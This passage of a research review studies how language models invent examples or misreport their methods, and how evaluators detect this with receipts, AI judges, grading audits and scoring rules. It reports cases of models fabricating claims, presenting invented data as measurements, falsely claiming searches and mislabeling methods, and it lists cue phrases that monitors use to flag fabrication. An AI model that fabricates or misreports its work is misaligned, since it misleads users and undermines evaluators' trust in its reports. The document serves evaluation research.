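Eight of the ten cases came from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. The search found none in frontier models, but some frontier models misreported their methods in a milder way. One problem was to calculate how far downwind people could smell a chemical from a factory stack, using a set of coefficients known as Turner's. Twenty-three responses used a different set, Briggs's, and 21 of these labeled the coefficients as Turner's. GPT-5.5 with reasoning was among the models that did this. Most of the 23 gave a distance of about 0.47 km, while the reference answer was 0.54 km. An evaluator who knew both sets of coefficients could find the mismatch from the equations in the responses, without needing a trace.

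Changing the inputs can help show whether a model calculated an answer or remembered it. Ran and colleagues made 1,730 versions of their problems with new numbers, so that a remembered textbook answer would be wrong. In 173 of 83,040 attempts, a model gave the original problem's answer anyway. An evaluator could test the coastline figure in a similar way by giving the agent data about an imaginary city, whose distance from the sea it could not have learned in training.

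### Receipts for individual claims

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, argues that each claim needs a receipt, meaning a pointer to specific evidence that a third party can check in a stored file. Unlike a citation that a model writes itself, a receipt has to let someone test whether the evidence supports the claim. It identifies the evidence for the answer but doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

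The study used synthetic financial and insurance documents, written for the project so that the origin of every fact was known. Its 41 questions were designed to need two to five linked look-ups, such as finding which memo a July committee meeting relied on and then who wrote it. Six models answered each question three times in two conditions. In the clean condition, they had only the documents that contained the answer. In the buried condition, they had to find those documents in the full set.

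| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, buried |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% |

The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the buried condition, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a rating (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional regrading, the share fell to about half, which still makes stated confidence a poor substitute for evidence.

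Each answer came with a list of evidence files. The published results cover accuracy, confidence and cost, but not how often those files supported the answers. The experiment therefore gives a reason to want such lists, but doesn't show how well they work.

### Accurate tables with an invented explanation

The paper's closest example of blending came from outside the experiment. On September 3, 2026, Sánchez was preparing the paper with help from Fable 5, one of the six models in the study. The model's replies contained accurate tables from the result files and three invented claims about the study's structure. It misdescribed what one script did, said the paper had no test involving long chains of look-ups, and assumed a study set-up it had not checked when it listed attacks a hostile reviewer might make.

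According to Sánchez, the model stated its invented claims as confidently as the measured numbers. Inconsistencies in its account prompted a check of the source files. When challenged, the model replied that the tables were real but that it had fabricated other claims.

This is one case, so it can't be used to estimate how often such blending occurs. Sánchez also built the benchmark, took part in the conversation and decided which claims were invented. The supporting record isn't public, though reviewers can request it. The mismatch between the claims and the files is much better evidence of invention than the model's confession, which adds little because it came after the user had objected. The conversation also can't confirm the model's explanation that it had invented the statements "to sound complete".

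Receipts would have helped with some of these claims more than others. A receipt for the claim about the script would have pointed to the script, where a reader could see what it did. No single passage can prove that a paper lacks a kind of test, so a receipt for that claim would have to point to the full study design, and the reader would have to do most of the checking.

### When the grading is wrong

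Sánchez linked each of 420 values in the paper to a location in a stored file, and a program confirmed that they all matched. That check can catch copying errors, but it can't show that the grader scored the answers properly.

The grader accepted a text answer if it contained the expected wording or a listed alternative, and a numerical answer if any number in it was close enough to the expected one. It could therefore reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". A more permissive program changed 46 verdicts from "wrong" to "right". It could only change verdicts in that direction, so this result doesn't show whether the original grader had also accepted wrong answers.

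To look for both kinds of error, Sánchez reviewed 84 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the grader had scored them. The audit recorded 94 decisions, including follow-up checks and rulings on disputed questions. Sánchez confirmed all 39 sampled verdicts on which the original grader and an automated recheck had agreed, but found the recheck too lenient in 4 of the 34 sampled cases where it had overturned the grader's rejection.

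The audit also found two questions that were defective when compared with their source documents. For a third, the answer key required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Three models happened to include that detail and earned all 12 correct marks on the question, while the other three earned none, so the apparent difference between the two groups came from the answer key.

These problems changed the main result. With all 41 questions, the fall in accuracy from clean to buried was statistically clear for four models. Without the two defective questions, it was clear only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.1-Pro. An evaluation of invented examples could go wrong in the same way, for example if a real city was missing from the answer key and so was counted as invented.

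### Matching a claim to its source and its log

A genuine citation and a genuine log may not belong to the same claim. The log might record a different run, or the source might have changed since the agent read it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, designed a receipt that ties together four things:

- the exact claim, with its position in the answer
- the passage cited as evidence
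- the version of the source that the agent read
- the ordered steps that led to the claim

The receipt stores hashes, short codes computed from this material. If someone alters or swaps any part, the codes no longer match. Hu and colleagues created 1,280 mismatches by exchanging parts between records, and their system detected 1,275. When they attached receipts to the wrong claims, the full receipt exposed 99% of the swaps, while a citation and a separate log exposed only 18%.

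An intact receipt can still point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. In 16 trials with deliberately misleading claims, a simple rule based on shared words accepted every one. A stricter check, tested on 384 pairs of claims and passages, wrongly accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims. Hu and colleagues therefore report separately whether a receipt is intact and whether its source supports the claim.

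The system also relies on the software that records the run. For example, a quotation from Qwen's fake API response would match the stored file. An evaluator would have to read the earlier steps in the log to find that the agent had written the file itself.

### Finding invented data and skipped steps

Agent logs can be too long for people to read in full, so some evaluators use language models to review them. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the work among several AI judges, each scoring one kind of problem from 0 to 3. Two of the judges are particularly relevant to invented material.

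The Logical Consistency judge gives full marks only if every statement can be traced to earlier content in the log, such as data or instructions. The Plan Adherence judge compares the agent's plan with its actions, and counts a skipped step as a failure even if skipping it didn't affect the answer. In one log, an agent planned to verify a statistic about women in computer science with a search tool. It didn't run the search, but wrote "I recall", gave the figures from memory and answered "30 years".

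Jia and colleagues compared the judges with people on 59 logs from research agents. They merged the two middle scores, leaving three levels.

| Measure | Logical Consistency | Plan Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Same score as people | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Share of known errors found | 82.9% | 89.2% |
| Share of flagged errors that people had assigned to that judge | 76.3% | 52.3% |

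The six judges' average agreement with people was 73.1%. The last row probably understates the judges' accuracy, because the human annotators missed some real errors. The figures also cover errors other than invention. Logical Consistency includes failures to follow instructions, such as leaving out a required marker at the end of a plan, so 88.1% isn't the judge's accuracy at detecting made-up data. That judge found 94.8% of the high-impact errors in its category, compared with 58.8% of the low-impact ones.

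An automated optimiser later rewrote the Logical Consistency instructions and added more specific warning signs:

- phrases such as "For this demonstration", "Let's simulate" and "I will assume"
- data that appear after a tool has failed
- exact prices, dates or measurements with no matching retrieval
- references to something "we determined earlier" when no earlier step determined it
- code that prints a description of a search without running one

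The measured agreement with people comes from the earlier, handwritten instructions. Jia and colleagues tested the optimised version with another AI judge. By that judge's count, the optimised version found 88.8% of the known errors, compared with 83.6% for the handwritten version. They did not report how well each new warning sign worked.

Where a cue phrase appears also matters. If an agent writes "For this demonstration" in its log but presents the made-up figures as measurements in its report, someone who reads only the report won't see the disclosure. The same phrase beside the figures in the report may be an adequate label. An agent can also invent data without using a cue phrase, so the evaluator still has to trace the figures to their source.

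### A proposed test for blended answers

These audits don't directly measure how often a model mixes unlabelled invented examples with real ones. The following test is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tried it yet.

1. Choose subjects with a small, fully documented set of real examples, and ask for more examples than exist. For instance, request ten when there are only six. Fix the date and define what counts, so that new or borderline cases don't cause disputes.
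2. Give every model the same request, without mentioning invented examples. Accept answers with fewer than ten items.
3. Have one reviewer decide whether each item is real or invented, using the evidence but not the rest of the answer. A second reviewer reads the full answer and decides whether it labels the item as invented.
4. Count a label only if a reader can tell which item it covers. A general warning at the top doesn't count, and neither does a remark that appears only in the log.
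5. Record false details about real things separately, since they need correction, not a label.
6. If the answer describes a search or another check, compare that statement with the log and report the result separately.

Suppose an evaluator makes 50 requests for ten examples each, and every subject has exactly six real examples. The model returns 460 items. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

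| | Labelled as invented | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Real item | 4 | 276 |
| Invented item | 126 | 54 |

The total rate of invention is (126 + 54) / 460, or 39%. The rate of unlabelled invention is 54 / 460, or 12%. The model failed to label 54 of its 180 inventions, or 30%.

Suppose a second model returns as many real and invented items as the first but labels only 18 of its 180 inventions. Its total invention rate is also 39%, but its rate of unlabelled invention is 162 / 460, or 35%. A checker that ignored labels would score the two models equally, although the second would mislead readers three times as often. The total rate alone would also not have shown that agents in SciIntegrity-Bench disclosed invention more often once the prompt no longer pressured them to finish.

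The evaluator also shouldn't rely on the rate of unlabelled invention alone. A model could reduce it to zero by calling every example hypothetical or by giving no examples. If it called every example hypothetical, many real items would be labelled as invented. To detect missing examples, the evaluator should also report how many of the real examples the model found. In the table, the model found 280 of 300, or 93%.

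Counting the answers that contain unlabelled inventions would show how widely the inventions are spread, which the item totals can't show. The 54 unlabelled inventions might be spread over all 50 answers, in which case every answer would need correcting. If no answer contained more than four, they might instead be concentrated in as few as 14 answers, and most readers would receive a list with no unlabelled inventions.

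## What makes models label invented examples or leave them out?

Developers can discourage invented examples by how they score a model, check its drafts, supply it with sources and write rules for its behaviour. Users have less control, but they can word a request to make the model less likely to invent examples. Most research on these remedies measures whether a model withholds a doubtful answer, and very little measures whether it labels an invented example.

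### Telling the model how errors count

Standard benchmarks reward guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, a question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers lose no points, the note tells the model to make its best guess.

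The rule can also offer credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. A correct answer then earns 1 point, abstaining earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing pays only if p is greater than t. To convert a score s on this scale to one with penalties, subtract t and divide by 1 − t:

s′ = (s − t) / (1 − t)

With t = 0.75, a correct answer still scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, so the two rules encourage the same choices.

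Stating the rule matters because some errors do more harm than others, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that hasn't been stated. Kalai and colleagues observe that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift.

They tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025 and earlier, using SimpleQA. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated credit for abstaining rose. The table gives average points per question, with 1 point deducted for each error. The last column adds the safeguard of having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree.

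| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every score, but the models were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

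Open rubrics also remove a reason for developers to reject the safeguard. When the question includes a rule that errors carry no penalty, the model uses its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. Under this rule, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 71% to 73% instead of falling.

### Do models follow the stated penalty?

Models responded much less in other tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with penalties of 0.1 to 100 points per error. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. Also instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

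The models' stated confidence still contained useful information. When Wang and colleagues withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the right threshold, all ten models' scores improved. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. None of the ten rose above zero, the score for always abstaining, because the models were often confident and wrong.

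The contrast could come from the two studies' different questions or from the models tested, since six of Wang and colleagues' ten were small or low-cost versions. The choice between a penalty and a credit probably doesn't explain it, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results with both in a small comparison.

A model may also abstain more often without adjusting to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the two effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The basic prompt told a model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. Moon then changed the wording or added a line.

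| Prompt | Average share of questions on which models abstained |
|---|---|
| Basic rule plus a line asking for a brief reply | 9% |
| Basic rule | 20% |
| Rule expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Basic rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

The models responded to being given the option to abstain, but hardly at all to the penalty for an error. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often.

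This kind of abstention withholds many correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold, the released version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered about 155 of those 483 (32%) correctly.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. Software asked the model whether its own answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was high enough. The software released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion depended on the questions used to set it up. When Moon set it up on one trivia collection and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects, the software released too many answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining.

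Training could teach a model to apply thresholds itself, though Moon's attempt was fragile. After training on thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 50% but 17% at the more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but that rose to more than 90% when Moon added a request to reply in a few words. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) pursues the same goal with rewards that change with the confidence target in the prompt. It discusses an opposing argument that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every level of risk.

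All of these tests used separate questions with one answer each. No one has yet tested whether a stated penalty would stop a model from adding Port Ellery to a list of real cities.

### How current models differ

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from a firm that compares AI models. It defines the hallucination rate as:

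wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The two GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the Claude figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). A model with a rate of 59% can get fewer than 59% of its answers wrong, because a model that knows most of the answers has few chances to guess.

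Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives enough detail to see the tradeoff. It used an earlier version of the benchmark, on which Argon's hallucination rate was 15% and GPT-6 Astra's was 51%. Those rates and the two models' accuracy imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 42 |
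| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 43 |

The overall score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the two models are nearly tied, but they would suit different readers. Someone who can check every answer gets 13 more correct ones from GPT-6 Astra, while someone who can't check gets fewer than half as many wrong ones from Argon. The benchmark doesn't show how many of those 13 answers Argon could have given but withheld, since it may lack the information.

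A better way to measure how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining is to change the instructions to a single model. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain on SimpleQA, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Abstaining had therefore lost it about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones, which means only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

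A better model can hallucinate less without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly.

### Asking about each item separately

A model can sometimes reject its own invented example when it checks that example alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) based a method on this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. If a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, the model writes a question about where she was born. If it answers Chicago, it removes her from the list.

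They tested this on Llama 65B, an early open model, with 56 questions that asked for people of a given profession born in a given city.

| Average per list | Ordinary answer | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wrong names | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of names that were correct | 17% | 36% |

Verification removed more than three-quarters of the wrong names but also about a third of the correct ones, and most of the remaining names were wrong. The method helped because the model did much better on narrow questions than on lists, answering about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

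Versions that hid the draft while the model answered the questions did better than a version that kept everything in one prompt. This agrees with Niwa and colleagues' later finding that some AI judges accept far more claims when they can see the full answer. Newer models have much more factual knowledge than Llama 65B did, so the 2023 percentages are useful mainly for comparing the two ways of asking.

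The method uses no outside evidence, so a model that lacks a fact can invent it twice. The wording of the question also matters. "When did Port Ellery introduce its charge?" assumes the town exists, and Dasu and colleagues found that models often accept such assumptions. "Is there a town called Port Ellery, and does it charge drivers?" lets the model reject the whole example.

Kalai and colleagues' safeguard is similar to this method but simpler, because it compares two complete answers instead of testing each item. It would work poorly for lists, since two lists of real cities can differ without either being wrong, and discarding the whole answer would lose the real cities along with the invented one. Checkers such as BAFE also test each item, but they don't rely on the model's memory.

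### What retrieval and citations fix

With retrieval, a model doesn't have to guess published facts, such as London's current charge. Citations also help by giving readers somewhere to check. A link to a nonexistent page is easy to detect, and software can reject any reference that never appeared in the search results, an approach the Earth science agent's developers used.

Neither step ensures that the source supports the claim. Suppose an answer states that Manchester has had a congestion charge since 2009 and links to a real 2008 news report. The link works and the headline mentions the city's congestion charge, but the article reports that voters rejected the charge.

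In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check whether citations supported the answers given by four search products. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These products are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the two measures are still useful for finding sentences without enough support and citations that don't support their sentences.

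Specialised collections don't remove the problem either. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve real cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without such a collection. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

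A real source can end up beside an unsupported claim in several ways. The model may write the claim from memory and then attach a page on the same subject. It may also combine two pages, or drop a condition such as "proposed" or "after a trial". If the user asks for ten cities and the search finds only four suitable ones, the model may fill the other six places from memory. Developers can reduce this risk by checking each claim against the cited passage and deleting claims that fail, though the checker will also make mistakes.

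### What published rules ask for

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and ranks possible outcomes. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague, and summarise it as a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last.

OpenAI's rule is vague because it ranks wrong answers last without specifying how much worse they are than no answer. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and no answer is worth 0, a penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of 9 both fit the ranking. A model should guess whenever it is more than 9% sure under the first penalty, but only when it is more than 90% sure under the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's frequent guesses therefore don't necessarily break the rule, even though some were wrong.

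The ranking also applies to each answer as a whole, but a list of four real cities and one invented one is only partly correct. If a user asks for ten cities, the best reply may be four real ones and a statement that the model has no more.

Anthropic's constitution covers invented content more directly by distinguishing sincere from performative assertions. Under it, Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty and be honest about what it did and didn't do. In principle, these rules cover both a made-up city in a factual list and a false claim to have searched for cities. But the Claude model in SciIntegrity-Bench still reported temperatures from an empty sensor file, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Developers also have to train for the behaviour and test it.

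### What a user can ask for

A user can't change a model's training, but can avoid asking for something that only an invention could complete. A request about congestion charges could read:

> List up to ten cities that charge drivers to enter a busy area. A shorter list is fine. Give a source for each city, or write "no source found". If a made-up example would help explain how a charge works, put it under a separate heading and call it imaginary in the sentence that introduces it.

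Researchers have tested some parts of this request more than others.

| Part of the request | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Permission to give fewer items | Tested. It removed padding on average when Barali and Paudel's models extracted items from documents, but the models missed more real items |
| A source for each item | Not tested as a way to reduce invention. It does make checking easier |
| The option to write "no source found" | Tested only indirectly. Usman found that GPT-5.5 usually admitted a gap in ordinary sentences but filled a required field every time |
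| A separate, labelled section for imaginary examples | Not tested |

Telling a model it may stop may work less well when it writes from memory, since a similar instruction backfired with the older models Ivgi and colleagues tested. Current models follow instructions much better, but nobody has repeated that test on them. Moon's results also suggest naming the alternative in plain words, since the models responded far more to "I abstain" than to a percentage. Threatening a model with a large penalty looks less promising, since the models Wang and colleagues tested reacted little to one.

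Asking for a source could backfire, because a model that has none may invent one to fill a required "Source" column. Accepting "no source found" as an entry gives the model an alternative. The user still has to open the sources, because a false reference can look just like a real one.

The agents in SciIntegrity-Bench disclosed their synthetic data much more often once the prompt no longer pressed them to finish, so models can label inventions when the task allows it. It is reasonable to infer that a separate section for imaginary examples would help in the same way, because the model could illustrate a point there without presenting the illustration as evidence. The word "imaginary" should also appear in the example's own sentence, since a reader who copies that sentence into a briefing will probably leave out the heading.
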